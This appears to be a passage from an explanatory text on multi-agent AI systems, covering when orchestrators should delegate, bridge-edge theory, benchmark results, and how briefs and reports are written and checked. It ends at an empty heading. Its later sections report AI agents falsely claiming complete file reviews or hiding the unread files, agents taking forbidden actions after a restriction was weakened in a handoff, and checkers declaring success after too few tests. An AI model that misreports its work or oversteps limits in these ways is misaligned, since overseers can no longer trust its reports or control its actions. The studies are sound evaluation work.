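One reason to delegate is to keep irrelevant material out of the orchestrator's context, because models often give worse responses as their contexts fill up. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while it diagnoses a fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, which stay in the agent's context for the rest of the diagnosis. A sub-agent could read the history instead and report the essentials in 50 to 100 tokens. Anthropic recommends delegating subtasks that produce more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, provided the orchestrator can specify what the sub-agent should return.

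Sub-agents can also search in parallel. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides a question into parts, and each sub-agent investigates one part and returns condensed findings. Anthropic describes the main benefit as thoroughness, since several contexts can cover more sources than one. This thoroughness uses more tokens, and Tran and Kiela read Anthropic's 2025 account of the system as attributing much of teams' advantage to extra computation.

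The third reason to delegate is specialised tools. According to Anthropic, an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and sub-agents with smaller sets make fewer mistakes of this kind. But Anthropic also offers a tool that finds other tools on demand, so the model doesn't have to read every description at the start. Anthropic says this can cut token use by up to 85 per cent and improve the choice of tools. Specialised tools are therefore a weaker reason to delegate than they used to be.

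### The case for one agent

Yan (2025), writing for Cognition in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, argued against splitting a task among sub-agents. Suppose two sub-agents are copying Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One misreads its brief and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine the two. Copying the user's request into both briefs would help, but the orchestrator usually has more context from the conversation and its own tool calls. Even with complete briefs, the sub-agents might choose clashing visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing.

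Yan argues that every action involves unwritten decisions, and that agents acting in parallel make them separately. His default was therefore a single agent, with a second model to condense the history if it grew too long.

This argument is strong for work whose parts have to fit together, such as a program, and much weaker for looking up unrelated facts. Yan himself saw a use for Claude Code's sub-agents, which at the time mostly answered questions and wrote no code. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan reports that Cognition now runs several kinds of team, and that the best ones let a single agent do all the writing while others search, advise or review. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each code change Devin proposes, about 58 per cent of them severe.

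The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which is an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share full histories. An agent that builds on earlier decisions needs to know about them, but a reviewer may question them better without seeing the reasoning that led to them. The bug counts come from a company that sells the reviewer, and they don't show how many of the same bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own work.

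Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on larger jobs, and Yan describes several difficulties with this. Managers give overly detailed instructions when they have little context on the code, and they write as if their sub-agents had the same context they do. Sub-agents don't pass on findings that other sub-agents need unless developers deliberately make them do so.

Anthropic has moved towards smaller teams. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to fold many routers, planners and specialist sub-agents back into the main agent. In its comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent that loaded specialised instructions only when needed often gave better results than a team, frequently at lower cost and with less delay. One company found it hard to keep a consistent tone across about a dozen specialists inside a customer-facing agent. Anthropic thinks many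 such designs copy the company's organisation chart, with one sub-agent for each department. It still recommends sub-agents where a long context measurably harms performance, where tasks can run in parallel in contexts that nobody needs afterwards, or where a single agent confuses its tools or receives conflicting instructions. These comparisons are Anthropic's own, but it sells tokens, so it has little commercial reason to recommend designs that use fewer of them.

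Both companies now favour letting sub-agents read in parallel but are wary of letting them write in parallel. This rule of thumb is useful, but it isn't enough to decide cases like the bus run, where every sub-agent only reads and calculates but C still can't start until B has reported.

### Bridge edges

Yuan and colleagues try to state exactly which tasks gain from being split, using a dependency graph of the task's steps. An edge in this graph means that a later action would be worth clearly less without an earlier step. An edge is a bridge if it is the only connection between two parts of the graph, ignoring the direction of the edges. They propose cutting the graph at its bridges and giving each remaining part to one agent. The parts always form a tree, because a loop of parts would provide a second route around one of the bridges.

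The four subquestions of the bus run are the purchase prices (A), the route lengths (B), the charging equipment (C) and the total cost (D), with the edges A→D, B→C, B→D and C→D. B, C and D form a triangle, so they stay connected if any one of the edges between them is removed, and only A→D is a bridge. By this rule, a sub-agent should find the purchase prices, and one agent should work out the other three together.

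If the plan counts as a node, A→D is no longer a bridge, because A and D both use the plan and stay connected through it when A→D is removed. When the graph includes every row of the bus table, the only bridge is the edge from D to the final answer, and cutting it would detach one minute of work.

The same problem affects most delegation. An orchestrator sends a brief, receives a report and usually continues to rely on what it knew before. The brief and the report are then two edges connecting the sub-agent's work to the rest of the graph, and neither is a bridge. Read literally, the rule would forbid much useful delegation. It seems more practical to loosen the rule and delegate work that has few connections to the rest, each easy to put into a brief or a report.

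### How much context a split saves

The argument for cutting at bridges starts from the text a model has to reread at every step. If step x adds c(x) tokens to the context, a single agent's context cost is

C(τ) = Σₜ Σ_{i<t} c(x_i)

For 20 steps of 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 190,000. (The earlier figure of 210,000 for the same run also counted the new text at each step.)

A sub-agent pays for its own history in the same way, and it also pays for whatever it imports from other parts:

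C(τ_k) = Σₜ Σ_{i<t} c(x_i) + Σ_{(p,q)} n_q · c(x_p)

The first term covers only the sub-agent's own steps. The second covers each bridge edge from an outside step p to one of the sub-agent's steps q. The imported text stays in the context for all n_q of the sub-agent's steps from q onwards.

Suppose one bridge splits the 20 steps into two groups of ten, and the second group needs the imported step from the start. Each group uses 45,000 tokens for its own history. The imported step adds 1,000 tokens at each of the second group's ten steps, so the total is 100,000 tokens, a little over half of what a single agent uses.

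Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge never raises this cost. The cut adds only the cost of carrying the imported step through the later part of the second group. A single agent would also have carried that step through the same part, along with everything else from the first group. The same argument applies to each further cut, so repeated cuts never raise the total.

But splitting can also lower the total when the cut isn't at a bridge. If the second group needed two steps from the first, the total would be 110,000. If it needed all ten, the total would be 190,000, the same as for a single agent. Under this formula, keeping work together never gives a lower total than splitting it, because the formula leaves out the writing of briefs, repeated instructions and information lost between agents. It also omits the summaries that long-running agents use to shorten their contexts,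 as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The formula therefore doesn't justify cutting only where there are few dependencies, but Yan's example of the clashing game parts gives a reason to do so.

In the bus run, suppose the orchestrator hands only the purchase prices to A and does everything else itself. If each piece takes as long as before, A reports at minute 7, well before the prices are needed, and the answer arrives at minute 14. Four sub-agents would also take 14 minutes, because B, C and D have to run one after another. At 1,000 tokens per step and per report, the formula gives a context use of 116,000 tokens for this split, compared with 190,000 for a single agent and 68,000 for four sub-agents. But four sub-agents would need four briefs and four reports instead of one of each.

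### Tests of the bridge-edge rule

An orchestrator cannot look up the bridges in advance, so Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, a method that predicts them as the work proceeds. After a step, SAIGE estimates which later steps will use that step's result. If only one will, and the connection appears to be a bridge, SAIGE starts a sub-agent for the work beyond it and waits for the result, retrying if the sub-agent fails. Agents store their results when they finish, and other agents fetch them only when they need them.

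The comparison included a single agent running in Codex and three published team methods. TDAG revises how it divides the task as results come in, DynTaskMAS schedules parallel work from a changing task graph, and Graph-of-Agents has agents refine one another's answers. Teams were limited to four agents, and sub-agents could not start sub-agents of their own. Two of the benchmarks involve code. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of hard command-line tasks, and NL2Repo requires building a whole Python library from one written specification. Deep Research Bench II grades research reports against criteria taken from expert reports, and AgentIF-OneDay covers everyday tasks with detailed instructions.

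Each cell below gives the score out of 100, followed by the input and output tokens in millions, summed over all agents.

| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | | | | |
| Single agent | 76.7 (475 / 8) | 48.7 (1,408 / 10) | 51.5 (2,805 / 7) | 53.6 (189 / 2) |
| TDAG | 71.5 (542 / 13) | 47.4 (1,562 / 15) | 54.4 (3,895 / 23) | 59.9 (218 / 3) |
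| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 (533 / 12) | 44.2 (1,386 / 15) | 53.4 (3,240 / 21) | 65.9 (233 / 4) |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.5 (621 / 16) | 41.0 (1,380 / 14) | 48.4 (3,816 / 23) | 52.7 (222 / 3) |
| SAIGE | 75.5 (501 / 10) | 49.2 (1,282 / 11) | 55.2 (2,745 / 20) | 71.8 (185 / 3) |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | | | | |
| Single agent | 77.1 (813 / 14) | 54.1 (1,953 / 12) | 52.8 (3,023 / 9) | 62.3 (236 / 3) |
| TDAG | 73.1 (990 / 17) | 51.2 (2,210 / 17) | 54.2 (3,404 / 26) | 66.6 (242 / 4) |
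| DynTaskMAS | 71.9 (1,021 / 16) | 52.3 (2,141 / 16) | 54.1 (3,250 / 25) | 67.2 (258 / 3) |
| Graph-of-Agents | 69.1 (1,165 / 18) | 45.4 (2,362 / 18) | 50.9 (3,672 / 25) | 62.8 (255 / 3) |
| SAIGE | 75.1 (922 / 16) | 53.3 (2,088 / 16) | 55.7 (2,891 / 25) | 74.4 (224 / 4) |

On the code benchmarks, all three older team methods did worse with both models than a single agent, while SAIGE roughly matched it. On everyday tasks, SAIGE led the single agent by 18 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 12 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Its lead on research tasks was only three or four points.

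The token totals support the theory less well. On research and everyday tasks, SAIGE used only 2 to 5 per cent fewer input tokens than the single agent, far less than the saving in the 20-step example. On research it also wrote nearly three times as many output tokens, which vendors usually charge more for. Its better scores may still come from cleaner contexts. In the low-scoring runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, single agents on these tasks often lost track of the work and stopped too early. But SAIGE also retries failed subtasks, so the comparison with a single agent doesn't separate the benefit of a fresh context from that of a second attempt.

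When Yuan and colleagues analyzed the runs, they found that tasks with more bridges gained the most from sub-agents. The research and everyday tasks had more bridges, and the code tasks had fewer because so many of their steps depended on one another. The paper's abstract confusingly says that sub-agents benefit "sparse bridge-edge structures", which could suggest that tasks with few bridges gain the most.

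This evidence comes from comparing four benchmarks that differ in many other ways. A stronger test would check whether tasks with more bridges gained more from delegation within a single benchmark. The annotation is also less exact than the mathematical definition. For their detailed example of each kind of task, Yuan and colleagues judged whether later work would fail or need a retry without a given earlier step, which is a reasonable substitute for the action value.

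SAIGE's predictions were only moderately accurate. On AgentIF-OneDay with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its F1 score was 0.66, where 1 means it found every bridge and proposed no false ones. Its precision (the share of proposed bridges that were real) correlated more strongly with good performance than its recall (the share of real bridges it found). Yuan and colleagues conclude that false splits do more damage than missed opportunities to split. However, they measured performance here as the score divided by token use, so a needless split lowers a method's performance partly by using more tokens.

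Missing a dependency can be just as harmful. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must build the game Doom for a MIPS processor and run it in a supplied simulator. The simulator's memory layout determines the correct build settings, but a faulty prediction left out this dependency. One sub-agent configured the build without knowing the layout and kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing the result.

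On AgentIF-OneDay, SAIGE's score rose from 62.5 with at most two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. Going from four to six agents also nearly doubled input tokens, from 185 to 352 million. Letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents lowered the score too. Tasks in this benchmark have an average of 2.82 bridges, and cutting at all of them would leave 3.82 parts, so a peak at four agents fits the theory. Fixing the graph before the run gave 68.9 with four agents, 2.9 points below the full method. An orchestrator that plans once and never revises the plan can evidently get much of the gain, at least while the team is small.

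### Six benchmarks and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They kept the prompts and tools the same and varied how the agents worked together, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

Their centralised team has an orchestrator that directs sub-agents over several rounds, much as in the bus run. Members of a decentralised team debate until they agree, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct messages between sub-agents. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the first entry means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

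| Benchmark | Task | Single agent, % | Centralised team | Independent team |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

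Debate helped slightly on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but that average includes a large gain in finance and a large loss in Minecraft.

In the finance traces, one sub-agent studied regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft traces, by contrast, a single agent could do the whole task by looking up a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. In the team, one agent handled the recipe and another the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, did necessary work.

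Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule to predict when teams help, and concluded that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the mean. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it.

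The rule also has exceptions among the averages. Centralised teams did much worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, even though single agents succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results within a benchmark, the interaction behind the threshold was no longer a confirmed effect. The single agent's success rate remained a reliable predictor by itself, but this mainly means that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. Their full model picked the best design for 87 per cent of held-out combinations, all from benchmarks already used to fit it. It predicted success rates much less accurately on a benchmark left out entirely. The 45 per cent figure is best treated as a reason to try a single agent first.

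It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens, but they report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams. Average success rates were almost identical, at 46.6 per cent for single agents and 46.3 per cent for centralised teams, so the teams must have used far more tokens of some kind. The extra tokens may explain part of the gain in finance, but not the loss in Minecraft. However, each team member in Minecraft was also allowed fewer turns than the single agent.

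### Splitting a question at equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled token use more tightly by using questions that need no tools. They took multi-hop questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections. Such questions require several facts in turn, as in "Where was the director of the film that won a certain prize born?" They tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each team had to divide the common allowance of thinking tokens among its members.

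A sequential team divides the question into ordered steps, and a parallel-subtask team divides it into pieces that agents solve at the same time. The other three designs give several agents the whole question. The agents take different roles, debate, or, in an ensemble, answer separately before a judge chooses among their answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over all models and both collections.

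| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

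A limit of 100 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning, so the results at that limit are not very informative. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent scores highest on average. At 10,000 tokens, it is less than one point ahead of the three designs that give agents the whole question and about three to four points ahead of the two that split it, so the remaining disadvantage comes from splitting the question.

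The one consistent exception to the single agent's lead is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 3 to 5 points higher at every limit from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela treat these differences as within the margin of error. Debate probably leads partly because Gemini tends to use less than its token allowance in a single call. At 5,000 tokens, prompting the single agent to analyse the question first cut debate's lead from 5.1 points to 1.5.

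Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The theorem states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages written from a text cannot reveal more about the answer than the text itself does. The consequence for accuracy follows from a simple construction. Take the best possible method of answering from M. Anyone who has C can write the same messages, apply the same method and do equally well, so the lowest achievable error with C is never higher than with M.

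This result assumes an ideal reader with no limits on attention or computation. A real model may miss a fact in a long context but use it when it appears in a short message. Tran and Kiela account for this by replacing C with a degraded version, the part of the context that the model uses. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this version is more informative than M, so a team can do better once the degradation is bad enough.

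The theorem also assumes that M comes from C. This holds when agents reason about a text they all start with, but not when a sub-agent brings in new information from a search engine. In the bus run, A's prices come from the web and were never in the orchestrator's context. A single agent could find the same prices, but the comparison then depends on whether it can read and keep track of everything the sub-agents would have read between them. Whether it can do so on research tasks is disputed, and the inequality doesn't settle it.

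Tran and Kiela tested the role of imperfect context by deliberately corrupting the input. They compared the single agent with the sequential team on MuSiQue, using Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent the team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar but weaker effect. Deleting tokens narrowed the gap at moderate levels but did not give the team a clear lead.

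They also added irrelevant sentences on related topics, the condition closest to the crowded contexts that Anthropic worries about. The single agent still did better than the team throughout. This is evidence against the idea that clutter alone justifies a team, at least for short questions like these. It is weaker evidence about sub-agents that do their own searching, because the team in this test started from the same cluttered text, whereas a searching sub-agent can keep its clutter away from the orchestrator.

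The two designs also succeeded on partly different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, both correctly answered the same 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions. The single agent alone got another 124 right and the sequential team alone another 72, for overall scores of 33.1 and 28.7 per cent. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent missed but sometimes distracted it from the question. Choosing the better design for each question would have raised the score to 39.2 per cent, but the orchestrator would have to choose before seeing either attempt, just as SAIGE has to predict a bridge before the run reveals it.

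## What a sub-agent's report tells the agent above it

A short report keeps the orchestrator's context small but leaves out how the sub-agent did the work. If A in the bus run reports only the purchase prices, the orchestrator can't tell whether a price came from a signed contract or a sales brochure, or which manufacturers A never looked at.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, describe the exchange of brief and report formally. The orchestrator, with a history H, sends a brief b. The sub-agent works through its own steps s₀ to s_n and writes a report r, which gives a second history:

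H_sub = (b, s₀, s₁, …, s_n, r)

Only the brief b and the report r pass between the orchestrator's history and the sub-agent's. If the orchestrator leaves a fact out of the brief, the sub-agent has to rediscover it or guess. The orchestrator, in turn, has to do without any finding that the sub-agent leaves out of the report.

### What a brief must contain

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early briefs in that system were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one sub-agent then studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early agents also searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, so a brief needs a stopping rule too. A sample brief about an outdated PDF, in lecture slides from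 UT Austin, requires the sub-agent to return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, and to stop after finding one falsifiable cause or after 12 minutes.

A good brief for B in the bus run might ask for the daily distance on each line, including empty trips to and from the depot. It would tell B to use the current timetable and leave energy use to others. B would return a table that cites a timetable page for each figure. It would stop when every line had a figure or after five minutes, and list any lines still missing. If the brief didn't mention empty trips, B could correctly measure what it was asked to and still cause C to plan too few chargers.

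Lan and colleagues also require the orchestrator to tell the sub-agent what it has already established, what remains uncertain, which leads have failed and why the subtask matters. They found that sub-agents given only an instruction tended to search aimlessly or reinvestigate settled facts.

Orchestrators often fail to pass on information they have. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines a system whose coding sub-agent sees only what the orchestrator writes in each call. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had a required detail but never gave it to a sub-agent. Most of these cases came from compliance reviews, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the rest 0.44. The 9.9 per cent is a lower bound, because a detail that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code counted as the sub-agent's mistake.

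A restriction can also reach the next agent in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handoffs in which a summary turns a firm stop into a caveat, or a named person's required approval into an optional check. In one condition, the restriction survived the handoff in 65.8 per cent of cases, and agents took the forbidden action in 30.8 per cent. Copying restrictions word for word into the brief is an easy precaution.

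### What makes a report checkable

A checkable report lets the orchestrator test a claim without repeating the work behind it. Sub-agent A can give a link and a date for each price, and B can list the lines it failed to measure. D can return the program that computed the total cost, so the orchestrator can rerun it in seconds with a different electricity price.

Some systems specify what a report must contain. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a result contains a summary, references to the evidence and a verdict of resolved or unresolved. The verdict depends on whether the evidence is sufficient, so a task can end as unresolved even when all the sub-agents have finished. If time runs out, the result also lists the remaining gaps. In *RobotUse* (2026), where sub-agents carry out physical subtasks, the report includes the outcome, the reason for it, any unresolved issues and a current image of the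 scene, which the orchestrator can compare with the written account.

Another option is to give the orchestrator the sub-agent's full transcript as well as its report. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) does this, and its orchestrator can also restart the sub-agent from exactly where it stopped. Reading the full transcript gives up most of the context that a report alone would save. A system could use less context by storing the transcript in a file and letting the orchestrator open it when a report looks doubtful.

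*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) supports keeping the record. Liu built 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each passed the next only a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent had gained from its history.

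Fresh agents with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had played all the rounds, so changing agents did not cause the loss. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70 and 82 per cent of these models' loss in the games where the loss was greatest. Asking writers to revise the old note, mark what they had verified or keep a list of open questions made little difference.

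Liu's explanation is that a rule may take several rounds to work out. Until then, a writer has only scattered observations and doesn't know which to keep. Something similar could happen in the bus run. Suppose A sees that every manufacturer has a long waiting list, and C sees that the electricity company is slow to connect new depots. Neither was asked about dates, so neither mentions the delay, and the orchestrator never learns that the buses would arrive too late for a subsidy. The risk grows when C summarises a report from its helper E and the orchestrator then summarises C's report. However, Liu tested successive agents in artificial games and does not claim the loss would be as large in real work.

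### SearchSwarm's harness

Lan and colleagues built SearchSwarm for long web-research questions. Its harness (the tools and instructions around the model) uses the same model for the orchestrator and the sub-agents. The orchestrator has a context of 128,000 tokens and each sub-agent has 64,000. All can search the web, open pages, look up academic papers and run Python, but only the orchestrator can start sub-agents.

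The harness's instructions require the orchestrator to delegate any investigation of more than a few steps and to verify any finding that would change the direction of the research. Sub-agents must cite a source that states or directly entails each important conclusion. If a sub-agent has seen only a snippet of the source in the search results, it must say so in the citation. It must flag or drop any claim it cannot support.

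In one recorded run, the question described an unnamed Australian motorway through a series of clues. Three sub-agents investigated different clues, and all three concluded that it was the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The orchestrator then noticed that the consortium building the motorway was not the one that had built the railway section in the question. Fulton Hogan was the only company in both consortia, so the orchestrator sent another sub-agent to find out whether Fulton Hogan had led both.

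The report said that it had. For the railway, it cited the company's own project page. For the motorway, it said that "multiple sources" confirmed the company's leading role, but it cited only Wikipedia and another wiki, which may share their text. The citations show how weak this support is, whereas without them the orchestrator would have had only the words "multiple sources".

To teach a smaller model to work this way, Lan and colleagues ran the harness on public sets of research questions and recorded the trajectories. In some runs, one model played both roles. In others, they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker sub-agents, because unreliable reports force an orchestrator to check more carefully. They kept the trajectories of an orchestrator and its sub-agents only if the orchestrator answered correctly, and removed any with invented citations or repeated identical tool calls. Some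 bad reports may still have passed this filter, since an orchestrator can reach a correct answer even when a report is wrong.

They then trained Tongyi DeepResearch, a research model with 30 billion parameters, to imitate the remaining trajectories. The training minimised

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | all earlier steps)

where aₜ is what the model wrote at step t, meaning its reasoning and its tool calls. Search results and sub-agents' reports appear only among the earlier steps. The model therefore learned how to respond to a report when acting as orchestrator, and how to write one when acting as sub-agent.

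On BrowseComp, the trained model scored 68.1 per cent, against 43.4 for the original, which never started a sub-agent even when Lan and colleagues gave it the harness. Some of the improvement does not depend on delegation. When they removed the delegation tool and tested both models on 200 of the questions, the trained model scored 52.0 and the original 43.5. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context in other ways, scored 67.9 on the full benchmark, so delegation is not the only way to get such a result.

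Lan and colleagues also tested the harness without any training, using DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 BrowseComp questions. The model scored 47.7 without sub-agents, 50.0 with a delegation tool but no guidance, and 57.7 with the full harness. The guidance evidently helps, but the full harness also made the model delegate much more often, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from citations, better briefs or more frequent delegation.

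The trained orchestrator's tool use suggests that it checks its sub-agents' reports. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, 26.4 per cent of its tool calls opened web pages and 11.1 per cent were searches, while its sub-agents mostly searched. Lan and colleagues found that it tended to follow the links in the reports.

### Checking a report or redoing the work

A check is worthwhile when it costs much less than redoing the work and has a good chance of catching an error. Let V be the cost of the check, R the cost of redoing the work, and L the harm from an error that nobody notices. Let p be the probability that the report is wrong and q the probability that the check catches the error. Accepting the report costs pL on average. If the orchestrator redoes the work whenever the check finds an error, checking costs

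V + pqR + p(1 − q)L

Checking is therefore cheaper than accepting when V < pq(L − R).

Suppose A reports three prices with links. Opening the links takes 1.5 minutes, finding the prices again takes six, and a wrong price does as much harm as losing 60 minutes. If one report in ten is wrong and the check catches 80 per cent of errors, the expected loss is six minutes for accepting the report, six for redoing the work (assuming the second attempt is correct), and about 3.2 for checking. If A gave no links, the orchestrator would have to search again to check the prices. V would rise to about six minutes, and checking would have the highest expected loss.

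The orchestrator can also give the check to another sub-agent. Anthropic recommends this when the checker can test a finished product, such as a program, without knowing how it was made. The main danger is that the checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. This corresponds to a low q in the formula. To prevent it, Anthropic recommends requiring the checker to run the complete test suite and try inputs that should fail. The checker's verdict is also a report, so it should include the test output.

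Omissions are much harder to check than statements. The orchestrator can check a price by opening the page it came from, but to confirm that A found every manufacturer, it may have to repeat the search. If A claims to have read all 40 documents in a folder, the orchestrator can easily check this against the log of A's tool calls, but it doesn't have that log if it sees only the report.

### False claims of complete work

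*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used such logs to test whether agents describe their work truthfully. It gave agents five file reviews: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a collection of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each review had 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects, and the files fit into the context of every proprietary model tested. The agents had to write a short assessment and state how they had scoped the review.

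A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the orchestrator or a sub-agent. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent), the agents left at least one file untouched. A judge model then compared the final response with the list of untouched files. In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the untouched files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of response misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and claimed to have read them all in full.

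The agents were free to delegate or not. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the reviews and had 40.

| Model | Runs with delegation | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaims, % of incomplete | All misleading, % of incomplete |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 75 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44 | 53 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 61 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
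| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 | 78 | 56.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 82 | 34.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 59 | 57.6 | 94.9 |
| Grok-4.6 | 5 | 82 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 40 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74 | 60 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74 | 60 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 67 | 62.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53 | 57 | 73.7 | 82.5 |

The zero for Claude Opus 5 may reflect this version of Claude Code rather than the model, which Anthropic describes as quick to delegate. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that this version included an instruction for Opus 5 not to start sub-agents unless the user asked.

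False claims often hid missed defects. Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to require thorough reading, so these rates don't show how often agents overclaim in ordinary work.

Smyth and colleagues compared incomplete runs with and without delegation for Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Agents explicitly overclaimed in 24 of 43 delegating runs (55.8 per cent) and in 63 of 85 non-delegating ones (74.1 per cent). The agents chose when to delegate, and did so more often in some reviews than in others, so we can't conclude from these rates that delegation makes agents more honest.

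That alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose agents overclaim in 50 per cent of incomplete runs on one kind of review and 80 per cent on another, whether they delegate or not. If 35 of the 43 delegating runs but only 17 of the 85 non-delegating runs come from the first kind, we would expect about 24 overclaims in the delegating runs and 63 in the others. These match the real totals, even though delegation has no effect in the example.

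The comparison also leaves out every complete run. These two models touched every file in 62 of the 105 runs in which they delegated and in 10 of the 95 in which they did not. The incomplete runs with delegation are therefore fewer and probably unusual. A drop in explicit claims may also only mean that more agents did not mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with six Claude and GPT models. They required sub-agents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

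| | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit overclaims, share of incomplete runs | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| All misleading responses, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring delegation made the reviews more thorough, and the share of all runs that ended in a misleading response fell from 46.0 to 30.5 per cent. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to admit it. It made fewer explicit false claims but more often didn't mention the gap. The two sets of incomplete runs are not fully comparable, because delegation changed which runs were incomplete.

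Delegation also changes what a misleading response means. When a single agent claims to have read a file it never opened, its own context contains the evidence that the claim is false. An orchestrator that makes the same claim may be repeating a sub-agent's false report, with no way to recognise that it is false. Smyth and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims unverified. Software could reduce this problem by attaching an automatically generated list of opened files to every report.

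### When suspicion helps and when it harms

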